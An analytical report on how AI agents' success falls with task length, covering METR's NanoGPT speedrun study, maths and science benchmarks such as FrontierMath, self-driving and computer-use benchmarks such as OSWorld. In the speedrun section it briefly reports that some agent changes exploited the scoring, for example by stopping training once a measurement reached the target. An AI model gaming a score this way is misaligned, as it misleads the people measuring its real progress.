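METR used the NanoGPT speedrun for its own measurement of return curves. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 successive records. METR (2026) explains in an April note that such contests are especially useful when the task resembles real AI research and the history of contributions roughly shows how much human effort was involved.

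METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only on smaller budgets. Measuring in dollars lets METR include the cost of experiments, which a measure based on working hours leaves out.

METR had to reconstruct the human return curve. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together improved training speed by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussions. Its total for the six records was about 37% below the contributors' total. In one case it estimated about 7 hours for work that had taken 40, most of it spent on reading and experiments that left little trace in the code. METR scaled up the model's estimates to match the interviews and settled on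 about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The work may have taken much longer than this, since the figure omits the published research that contributors built on. This error is the opposite of the one the WeirdML author suspected. Language models seem to have overestimated the time for work that no one had done and underestimated it for finished work whose failed attempts they couldn't see, so it would be a mistake to correct all such estimates by the same factor.

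METR then ran six models, starting from record 78, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 graphics processors for its experiments, which accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-ran each solution reported as an improvement more than 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it disappeared in the re-runs, so their expenditure horizons are $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR calculated how these two models' horizons would change if human progress cost less or more.

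| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that an error in the human cost should leave the models' relative positions largely unchanged. This is true between the two higher costs, where Claude Opus 4.8 stays about one and a half times ahead. At $1,000, however, its horizon is 27 times shorter than at $2,500, and GPT-5.5 overtakes it. The $14,400 figure is also more than any agent could spend, so it presumably assumes no further progress after the run ended.

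The contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas and praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". Some changes exploited the scoring, for example by stopping training as soon as a measurement reached the target. If only acceptable changes are counted, Claude Opus 4.8 keeps about 60% of its speedup and GPT-5.5 keeps about half.

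METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the contest, on which people have spent an estimated $250,000 worth of labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also left out people working with agents, who might do better than people or agents alone.

At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, and it buys the same speedup whether it is spent on Claude Opus 4.8 or on a person. This is not equivalent to a 22-hour horizon for software tasks, because it isn't based on a 50% success rate. With only one run per model, scoring the agent against speedup thresholds would show it passing every threshold below its final speedup and failing every one above it, so there would be no gradual decline in success to measure.

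Repeated runs would give a slope, but it probably wouldn't be constant. METR found that each further 1% improvement took people about the same amount of work as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. At 16 hours per 1%, going from 8 to 16 hours of work adds half a percentage point of improvement, and going from 16 to 32 adds a full point. If the spread of the agent's results stays the same, its log odds of success fall twice as far with each successive doubling. The curve would then steepen with task length, and a single β could not describe it.

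### Tasks that call for judgment

Time determines the ranking in the speedrun, but researchers also make decisions that no program can score, such as which question to study. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they do significantly worse when the work requires strategic judgment.

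METR's November report, by Kinniment and colleagues, tested judgment with tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Length alone is unlikely to explain the complete failure at designing evaluations, even though a good design might take a person weeks. If the work takes a person 40 hours, about the horizon of the best models on METR's newer tasks, an agent on the software curve should produce a useful design half the time, and ten independent attempts would all fail only about once in a thousand times. If it takes 160 hours, the success rate at a slope of 0.6 is 23%, and ten attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. So either the models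 are much worse at this work than at software of the same length, or METR's staff set a very high standard. Comparing the agents' designs with people's, scored by judges who don't know who wrote them, would help to separate these explanations.

Scoring an argument is better evidence that length is not the main obstacle. A person probably takes minutes or hours to read and mark an argument, which is well within recent models' horizon on software tasks. If models still do worse than people, they are already weak at short judgment tasks. This would mean a shorter horizon for judgment, but it would not show whether success falls more steeply with task length. Testing that would require judgment tasks of several lengths.

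Training may explain the gap. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to mechanical scoring because it favours clear-cut tasks, an objection similar to Witkin's. If so, the software curve may overestimate success at every task length for research that depends on judgment.

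### No separate slope for research

None of these studies provides a slope for machine-learning research that can be compared with the 0.6 for software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closest. It reports success rates for internal research tasks in two bands of estimated length, but those tasks include writing code and monitoring training runs as well as research itself.

METR's software slope of 0.6 also reflects some research tasks, so it can't serve as a pure software value to compare research against. The seven RE-Bench tasks would make up half of the 14 longest tasks in TH1.0. If research is harder for agents than software of the same length, these tasks lowered success at the long end and made the pooled curve steeper; if it is easier, they made the curve flatter.

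RE-Bench's design could make it possible to estimate the missing slope, which is how steeply an agent's success falls as tasks get longer. People's scores at several time budgets show how much they gain with each doubling of time, and repeated runs show how much an agent's scores vary. Dividing the gain by the variation would give a slope for each task, and comparing the seven tasks would show whether research has a typical slope.

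## Mathematics, science questions and programming contests: curves from published scores

Computers can check answers to mathematics problems, science questions and programming contests, so published scores exist for many models. In July 2025, METR used such scores to compare horizons across domains, choosing benchmarks for which it could also estimate how long the tasks take people. This allowed a broad comparison with almost no new runs of its own, but most of the human times are rougher than those for METR's own tasks, and METR could measure the slope for only about half of the benchmarks.

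### Fitting a curve to published scores

METR's method depended on how detailed the published scores were. When METR had a score for each task or benchmark split, it fitted both h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the scores most probable.

Where METR had only an overall score, it assumed its software slope of 0.6 and solved for h alone. For any value of h, the curve gives a success rate at each task length. METR averaged these rates over the benchmark's estimated task lengths and adjusted h until the average matched the published score. Raising h always raises the average, so only one value of h matches the score.

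The assumed slope has little effect on the calculated horizon when a model scores near 50%, but a large effect when it scores much higher or lower. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 5-minute, 20-minute and 80-minute tasks. The table shows the horizon calculated from the same overall score under three slopes.

| Assumed slope β | Horizon if the score is 60% | Horizon if the score is 90% |
|---|---|---|
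| 0.25 | 65 minutes | 177 hours |
| 0.6 | 36 minutes | 6.4 hours |
| 1.4 | 30 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The longest of the three horizons is about twice the shortest at 60% success and about 80 times the shortest at 90%. METR similarly warns that the method can produce large errors when a horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length.

Every benchmark treated this way gets a slope of 0.6, regardless of how agents performed on its short and long tasks, so the matching slopes are not evidence that the slope is the same across domains.

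METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too weakly for a horizon to mean much. This rule excluded Video-MME, a set of questions about videos. The rule can only exclude benchmarks with detailed scores, so it could not have excluded MATH, a set of contest problems for which METR had only overall scores. METR had therefore confirmed that success falls with length on some of the remaining benchmarks and assumed it on the others.

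METR also tried using price as a stand-in for task length on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with a job's price, so METR did not calculate a horizon in dollars.

### Horizons and growth in early 2025

METR reported most horizons as ranges for groups of domains. A dash in the table means METR gave no separate figure in its text. The slopes for MATH, RLBench and the two computer-use benchmarks are assumed, and METR listed per-task scores for these benchmarks among the data it still wanted.

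| Domain and benchmark | Source of human times | Slope | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: METR's task suite | Mostly timed attempts | Measured | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | Estimates for engineers who know the code | Probably measured | – | – |
| Programming contests: LiveCodeBench | One researcher's usual times on similar problems | Measured | 50 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months |
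| Contest mathematics: MATH | One researcher's timed attempts | Assumed | 50 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics: Mock AIME | An assumed division of the exam time | Measured | 50 to 200+ minutes | About 3 months |
| Science questions: GPQA Diamond | Two experts' times for each question | Measured | 50 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use: OSWorld and WebArena | Recorded demonstrations | Assumed | 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning | Similar to software |
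| Self-driving: Tesla FSD | Distance at assumed speeds | Fixed by assuming a constant failure rate | – | About 20 months |
| Robot manipulation: RLBench | Length of demonstrations | Assumed | – | – |
| Video questions: Video-MME | Length of the video | Measured, too shallow | Excluded | Excluded |

METR concluded that its suite was typical of software and reasoning benchmarks in both horizon and growth rate. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain. In a September 2026 copy of its page of current horizons, METR still describes the trends in other domains as similar but the absolute horizons as different.

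To calculate a doubling time, METR kept only models that set a new record and drew a smoothed line through their horizons. It then measured how long the line took to pass from the shortest 2% of a benchmark's task lengths to the longest 2%. Many of the horizons are longer than the benchmark's longest tasks, but this method gives them little influence on the growth rate.

METR expects all these benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same fields. The benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which makes them convenient for training. People may also build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster than it is across the economy.

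### Where the human times came from

The MATH benchmark has five difficulty levels. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, built an app to time himself on its practice problems and continued until he had four examples at each level. He got 24 of 28 right without a calculator. METR then assumed that the times at each level follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and lengthened them to allow for his mistakes.

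Four examples are too few for a precise average. If problems at one level typically differ from the average by a factor of two, an average of four still has a typical error of about 40%. A uniformly slow or fast solver would shift the horizon without affecting its growth, but errors that differ between levels would distort both. These errors can't affect the slope, because METR assumed its value.

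For the AIME, which has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes, Kwa estimated how test-takers should divide their time. He assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, with the others spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. If the times add up to 180 minutes, they range from about 4.8 to 24 minutes.

METR then divided each time by the estimated chance that a person answers the question correctly. The result is the total time spent if one person after another tries until someone succeeds. For someone who would score about 10 out of 15, METR estimated that chance at 98% on the first question and 10% on the last, which widens the range of times to about 5 minutes to 4 hours.

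That adjustment makes the slope much shallower, because it widens the range of times from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. A slope of 0.6 on the adjusted scale would be about 1.4 on the original one. More than half of the range of "length" in the Mock AIME curve comes from estimates of how often people fail, so the curve partly compares difficulty for people with difficulty for models.

LiveCodeBench consists mostly of problems from two programming sites, LeetCode and AtCoder. For LeetCode problems, Kwa used the approximate times they had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. Within each difficulty level, he spread the times from half to twice these values. METR did not adjust for failure on LiveCodeBench or its own suite, so the LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME slopes measure different things.

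### The steep curve on LiveCodeBench

Success fell much more steeply with estimated time on LiveCodeBench than on METR's own tasks. METR calculated that the slopes could be equal only if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than the five times it had assumed.

This comparison gives an approximate value for the slope. A 40-fold difference is log₂ 40, or 5.32 doublings, so at a slope of 0.6 the log odds fall by 3.19. A model that solved 83% of the easy problems would solve 17% of the hard ones. With only a fivefold difference in time, the same drop takes place over log₂ 5, or 2.32 doublings:

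β = 0.6 × log₂ 40 / log₂ 5 ≈ 1.4

At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about four, so the 80% horizon is half the 50% horizon. On METR's software tasks, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

Alternatively, the times may be wrong. If easy problems take 8 minutes and the true slope is 0.6, hard ones would have to take more than five hours, or 40 times as long. METR considers that unlikely, but it has little confidence in the times. A smaller error would still affect the slope, which would be about 0.8 if hard problems took 15 times as long as easy ones. METR notes that the estimates may be inaccurate if newer versions contain more problems from Codeforces, a site with much harder problems.

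METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than being longer. For example, a hard problem might depend on an unusual algorithm that takes little time to write down once someone has thought of it. If METR is right, the curve is steep partly because the longer problems are also of a different kind, and making an easy problem longer would not lower success nearly as much.

Part of the steepness may also come from leaving out human failures. If people solved hard problems one-eighth as often as easy ones, the adjustment that METR used for the AIME would turn a fivefold difference in time into a 40-fold one, and the slope would fall to 0.6. This wouldn't make LiveCodeBench comparable with METR's suite, though, because the same adjustment would flatten the suite's curve too.

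### Why the slope fades on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, each with time estimates from two experts. These estimates predicted the success of the older, weaker GPT-4 Turbo fairly well. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions correctly, the relationship was weak. METR left out models with slopes below 0.25, so the benchmark's trend line ends before some of the best-performing models.

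Faulty questions could produce this pattern. Suppose that 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, regardless of how long the questions take, and that two models each have a true slope of 0.6. Their scores on short questions are compared with their scores on questions that take eight times as long. For simplicity, this example ignores guessing.

| Model | True success, short and long | Scored success, short and long | Slope from the scores |
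|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% and 20% | 54% and 18% | 0.56 |
| Stronger | 98% and 89% | 88% and 80% | 0.21 |

The weaker model fails mostly because the questions are too hard for it, so errors in the answer key hardly change its slope. The stronger model rarely fails for that reason. Most of its recorded failures on short questions come from errors in the key, and its slope falls below METR's cut-off of 0.25.

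METR has not established whether faulty labels or something else explains the long horizon and shallow slope of OpenAI's o3-mini, and has proposed a further statistical analysis to find out. GPQA Diamond also has few questions and a narrow range of times, which makes any slope uncertain. More capable models may fail some short questions because they don't know a required fact, which has little to do with the question's length.

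On Mock AIME and LiveCodeBench, the slope stayed about the same as models improved. One likely reason is that METR's task lengths for both benchmarks partly reflect difficulty. LiveCodeBench's times come from its easy, medium and hard labels, and Mock AIME's depend heavily on how many people get each question wrong. The GPQA times, by contrast, are experts' estimates for individual questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the slope also stayed about the same on METR's suite, where most of the times come from people who did the tasks.

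### Testing the assumed slope

METR checked its method on benchmarks for which it had more detailed data, using only their overall scores. On its own suite, the horizons calculated this way were always within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. Because the assumed slope of 0.6 came from that same suite, the check shows that the calculation works when the slope is right but doesn't establish that 0.6 is right for other benchmarks.

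On LiveCodeBench, a harder test, the assumed slope exaggerated progress. If every problem takes 20 minutes, the assumed slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 4 minutes to a model that scores 20% and 99 minutes to one that scores 80%, a difference of 4.6 doublings. If the true slope is 1.4, the horizons are about 10 and 40 minutes, a difference of two doublings, so the assumed slope would make the doubling time less than half of its true value. MATH could have the same problem, but METR had no detailed scores to check.

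On GPQA Diamond, the best models have slopes below 0.6, so assuming 0.6 should shorten their calculated horizons and slow the apparent growth. METR calls this the opposite of the LiveCodeBench case. But in its text, METR describes growth as faster when estimated from overall GPQA scores than from individual questions, which doesn't fit that explanation. The two estimates also used different collections of results, so the assumed slope was not the only difference between them.

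For the AIME, METR compared scores collected online with those from Epoch AI, an institute that runs its own tests. Growth appeared faster in the online scores, probably because they lacked results for models from early 2024. Missing results also affect LiveCodeBench, where the earliest score was for Claude 3 Haiku. METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would have done much better, so including it would have raised the starting point and slowed the measured growth.

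### Self-driving cars and robot arms

For self-driving, METR used reports of the average distance Tesla cars travel before the driver has to take over (a "disengagement"). The data came from a website that combines surveys with two tracking apps. METR gave city and highway driving equal weight and converted distance into time at 30 and 60 miles per hour, respectively. An hour without a disengagement counts as success on an hour-long task.

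If the chance of a disengagement per minute never changes and the average time between them is k, the chance of driving for time t without one is

p = e^(−t/k)

This equals one half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averages an hour between disengagements has a 50% horizon of 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The ratio of the two is always 3.1, which corresponds to a logistic slope of about 0.85. This slope follows from METR's assumption of a constant failure rate, so, like the 0.6, it is assumed rather than measured.

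Still, the relationship between length and failure is unusually simple in driving. The second hour of a drive need not be harder than the first, and a longer trip only gives the car more chances to fail. In mathematics and programming, longer tasks often require different ideas than shorter ones.

The horizon is uncertain because drivers may turn the system on only where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but could not get comparable data. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes only Tesla's system and may not reflect progress in self-driving as a whole.

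RLBench tests how well models control a robot arm. METR used the length of the demonstrations for 18 tasks as the human times, and it had only the models' overall scores. A demonstration's length shows how long a movement takes once it has been planned, but may not indicate how hard the movement is to plan. RLBench therefore offers no evidence about how steeply success falls with task length in robotics.

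### Recorded solving times on Project Euler

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* measures how steeply AI agents' success falls with task length in mathematics. Project Euler is a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a computer program, and it records how long after publication each user submits the correct answer. The paper combines these times with 3,840 attempts by AI systems on 50 puzzles published between May 2025 and April 2026. It measures a puzzle's length by the geometric mean of the five fastest human times, since slower users may have started days after the puzzle appeared.

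The study gives 50% and 80% horizons, from which the slopes in the last column follow.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.28 hours | 1.35 hours | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.38 hours | 1.27 hours | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.57 hours | 1.30 hours | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.82 hours | 0.74 hours | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 hours | 0.23 hours | 1.08 |
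| o4-mini | 0.37 hours | 0.18 hours | 1.33 |

The slopes for all 17 models that the study tested without extra problem-solving software range from about 0.8 to 2.0, with a median of 1.3. All are above 0.6, and the median is close to the 1.4 calculated for LiveCodeBench. The two sets of human times come from entirely different sources, so this agreement makes it less likely that bad time estimates alone explain LiveCodeBench's steep curve.

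The slope depends on the choice of human times, but less than the horizon does. With times from the single fastest person on each puzzle, GPT-5.4's horizon was 2.7 hours and its slope was 0.83. With times from the 50 fastest people, its horizon rose to 107 hours and its slope fell to 0.53, while the slopes for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were 1.03 and 0.89. The best models' 50% horizons are also uncertain because only three or four puzzles took people longer than those horizons.

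Contest problems may have steep curves because problems that are equally hard for humans are also about equally hard for a model. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 solved more than 67% of contest problems in a fairly hard band and solved every problem in the band at least once in four tries, so its failures there were due to chance. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, much of the variation in success was between tasks of the same length, which flattens the curve.

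The longest horizon on Project Euler also rose quickly, from 0.09 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.28 hours for GPT-5.4 a year later, doubling about every 75 days. But the study's trend line is based on seven models, and some of the fastest human solvers may have used AI.

### FrontierMath before and after its corrections

FrontierMath includes much longer problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The problems are original and have answers that a computer can check. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), most Tier 4 authors were professors or postdoctoral researchers who spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed it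 into one question.

The estimates of human effort are broad. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks. No curve can be fitted without a time for each problem, but scores for two groups of tiers allow a rough calculation.

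In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4, a drop of 0.49 in log odds. If a typical Tier 4 problem takes eight times as long as one from the lower tiers, the slope is 0.16 per doubling of task length. A slope of 0.6 would require Tier 4 problems to take less than twice as long, which is hard to reconcile with the weeks they took their authors.

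This shallow slope is doubtful for two reasons. Epoch had only 48 Tier 4 problems to test, so chance could have moved the 38% by about 14 points either way. Epoch also found errors in 42% of all problems, and in June 2026 it released a second version that corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. If a third of the original problems in each group had been impossible to answer correctly, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 75% of the valid problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 57% in Tier 4, and the slope would be 0.27.

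Another possible cause is that problems requiring similar human effort differ greatly in how hard they are for models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs. It failed the rest in every run, unlike the contest problems that it could solve on some tries. Some of the unsolved FrontierMath problems were presumably the faulty ones.

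Models also found shortcuts. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, told 量子位 that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own. With a shortcut, a model can do much less work on a problem that takes a person weeks by the intended route. If shortcuts were more common on long problems, success would fall less steeply with task length.

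### What remains after Tier 4

When FrontierMath's Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Astra also solved the only problem no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier model, did no better on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI has access to than on the ones Epoch withheld.

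Scores this high barely constrain the horizon. Epoch scores models on 41 of the 43 problems because the other two are public, so 97.6% means one failure. If every problem took an expert one working week, Astra's horizon would be about 71 weeks at a slope of 0.6 and 6 weeks at a slope of 1.4. One more failure would cut the 71 weeks to 31.

Older and weaker models still fail often enough on the corrected problems to show a slope. To calculate it, Epoch would have to publish these models' scores by tier and better estimates of how long each problem takes.

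Models can still be tested on harder mathematics, such as the 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Nobody had solved these problems when Epoch chose them, so no one knows how long they take a person. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

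Writing a proof in Lean can also be a much larger task than finding it. For another Erdős problem, OpenAI's model produced an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to establish a known result from scratch. A model might therefore find a solution and still fail the test.

Astra's success rate over repeated attempts differed sharply between problems. With larger budgets and varied set-ups, it solved five problems at least once. It succeeded in all six attempts at one and all four at another, but in only one of three attempts at each of two others. It made 172 further attempts across most of the remaining problems and solved none of them. Epoch proposes measuring how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts, which would give a curve of success against the money spent on running the model instead of the time a person needs.

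## Computer use and web browsing

METR's 2025 comparison found that agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on desktop programs and websites than on software and reasoning tasks, but it assumed that success falls with task length at the same slope as in software, 0.6. Scores grouped by how long the tasks take people give rough estimates of the actual slope, and newer benchmarks show whether the gap has closed.

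### What the agents do

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 tasks, such as centring a document's title or extracting the subtitles from a video, on a virtual computer running the Ubuntu operating system. The agent receives a screenshot, a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen, or both. It replies with a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and then sees the result. The agent continues until it declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit, originally 15. A program then checks the files and settings.

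*WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks, all in a browser. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists WebArena's sites as a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service, a content management system and a map. Agents can read the underlying structure of a page, so they can identify a button without judging its position on the screen.

Xie and colleagues timed computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or programs before. The median time was 112 seconds for OSWorld tasks and 35 seconds for a sample of 100 WebArena tasks. The students completed 72.36% of the OSWorld tasks. To allow for the failures, METR divided all the OSWorld times by 0.7236, which raises every time estimate by 38% and leaves the slope unchanged.

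METR took its human times for WebArena from published recordings of people doing the tasks. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports human recordings for 179 of the benchmark's 812 tasks. If METR used the same recordings, its human times cover less than a quarter of the tasks.

### How much the assumed slope matters

OSWorld's three groups of tasks make it possible to calculate how the assumed slope affects the horizon. People take under a minute on 29% of the tasks, one to three minutes on 40%, and longer on most of the rest. The horizons in the table are calculated to match each overall score, assuming typical times of 30, 100 and 400 seconds for the three groups and applying METR's correction.

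| OSWorld score | Horizon if β = 0.3 | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2% (April 2024) | 1.3 seconds | 11 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 42.5% (2025) | 71 seconds | 98 seconds | 109 seconds |
| 83.5% (June 2026) | 2 hours | 21 minutes | 10 minutes |

The first score is the best that Xie and colleagues obtained, and the second was the highest on the public leaderboard when Epoch AI discussed METR's results in 2025. The third is Claude Opus 4.8's score on OSWorld-Verified, a later edition of the benchmark.

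The leading score in 2025 was close to 50%, so the assumed slope hardly affected the horizon. Horizons of 71 to 109 seconds are 55 to 85 times shorter than METR's 100 minutes for software, a ratio well within the range METR reported. An error in the slope therefore can't explain the gap between computer use and software.

METR's finding that computer-use horizons doubled about as fast as software ones is less secure, because the doubling time depends on the slope assumed. Over the 26 months covered by the table, the horizon would have doubled every 2.1 months with a slope of 0.3, every 3.8 months with 0.6 and every 5.8 months with 1.2. The 3.8-month estimate is close to METR's four months for software only because it uses METR's software slope.

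### A slope from the original results

Xie and colleagues published success rates by human time for one agent, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images.

| Human time | GPT-4V's success | Students' success | GPT-4V's log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 16.78% | 84.91% | −1.60 |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 13.12% | 81.08% | −1.89 |
| Over 3 minutes | 4.59% | 49.57% | −3.03 |

With typical times of 30 and 400 seconds for the first and last groups, the slope is

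β = (3.03 − 1.60) / log₂(400/30) = 1.43 / 3.74 ≈ 0.38

This is shallower than METR's 0.6, but the estimate is uncertain because the agent solved only about five of the 111 longest tasks. The 95% interval from chance alone is roughly 0.1 to 0.7, which includes the assumed value. Adjusting each group's time for its own human success rate, instead of using 72.36% for every group, would stretch the time scale and lower the estimate to 0.32.

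The test's 15-step limit makes success fall more steeply with task length, because an agent that needs a few extra steps can still finish a short task but not a long one. The 30 impossible tasks probably make the fall shallower. An agent passes these by declaring that they can't be done, so one that gives up easily will pass some of them regardless of length.

### Do misplaced clicks explain the gap?

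Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often described the right action and then clicked in the wrong place. METR suggested that poor tools for actions like clicking might explain the short horizons, though perhaps not the one on WebArena.

GPT-4's scores support that doubt. It completed 14.41% of WebArena tasks and 12.24% of OSWorld tasks, although the WebArena tasks took people about a third as long. If the difficulty came mainly from finding coordinates on a screen, GPT-4 should have done much better on WebArena. *Environment Maps* reports that giving an agent a structured description of the WebArena sites raised its success from about 14% to 28%, so many of its failures came from not knowing how the sites worked.

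Click errors also can't easily explain the slope of 0.38. In that test, GPT-4V saw numbered boxes around the items on the screen and chose a number instead of estimating coordinates, yet it still succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer.

A fixed chance of failure per action would produce a different pattern from difficulty that grows with human time. If each action ruins the task with probability q, the chance of completing n actions is

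p = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each action has the same independent chance of success, doubling the number of actions squares the success rate. If actions also increased in proportion to human time, GPT-4V's success rate would fall from 16.8% on the shortest tasks to about 0.3% on tasks that take humans 3.3 times as long. It actually scored 13.1% on those tasks.

However, human time is an imperfect guide to the number of actions, since people also spend time reading and looking for menus. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives the fewest actions a person would need for every OSWorld task. The next table compares its averages with GPT-4's success in the original tests. The last column shows what the success rate would be if every action had the same 34% chance of failure, a figure chosen to match the first row.

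| Programs | Fewest actions, on average | GPT-4's success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and image editors | 3.2 | 27% | 27% |
| Operating system | 3.9 | 21% | 20% |
| Browser, email and video player | 5.9 | 26% | 9% |
| Office programs | 9.5 | 4% | 2% |

A fixed failure rate fits three of the groups well, but GPT-4 did about three times better than predicted on browser, email and video tasks. The poor result for office programs may also have other causes, such as crowded spreadsheets and the 15-step limit. Spreadsheet tasks need 13.2 actions on average even without mistakes, so the limit leaves almost no room to recover from one.

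The formula also assumes that an agent can't undo an error. Abhyankar and colleagues studied GTA1, an agent with one model for planning and another for locating items on the screen, on 39 tasks. In 23% of its failures, the plan was correct but the second model kept supplying the wrong coordinates. When asked to make Bing the default search engine, the agent wasted 72 of its 100 steps in such loops of repeated errors. It escaped from 54% of the loops it entered, so a misplaced click often delayed the agent without ending the attempt.

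The ratio of agents' steps to people's does not necessarily rise as tasks become harder. *UI-CUBE* (2025) found that Claude Computer Use 4.0 took 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 2.1 times as many on complex ones. Abhyankar and colleagues report that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. But those figures compare a success rate with an efficiency score that also penalises steps spent on failed tasks, so they probably overstate the extra steps on completed tasks.

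These agents can also be slow. One took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job Abhyankar and colleagues expect a person to finish in under 30 seconds.

### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

By July 2026, the best agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), well above the students' 72.36%. Scores this high leave few failures from which to estimate how success falls with task length.

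*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces the short tasks with 108 longer ones, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent must claim travel expenses. It reads the employer's policy, finds receipts in an email inbox, checks them against bank records, takes an employee number from an old claim and completes the form. One attempt took 493 steps and earned 76% of the points. In some other tasks, new messages change the instructions while the agent is working.

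The human times, labelled "expected time" in the benchmark, are approximate. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the benchmark's developers combined the midpoints. The table shows how often four models completed every part of a task within 500 steps.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
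| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
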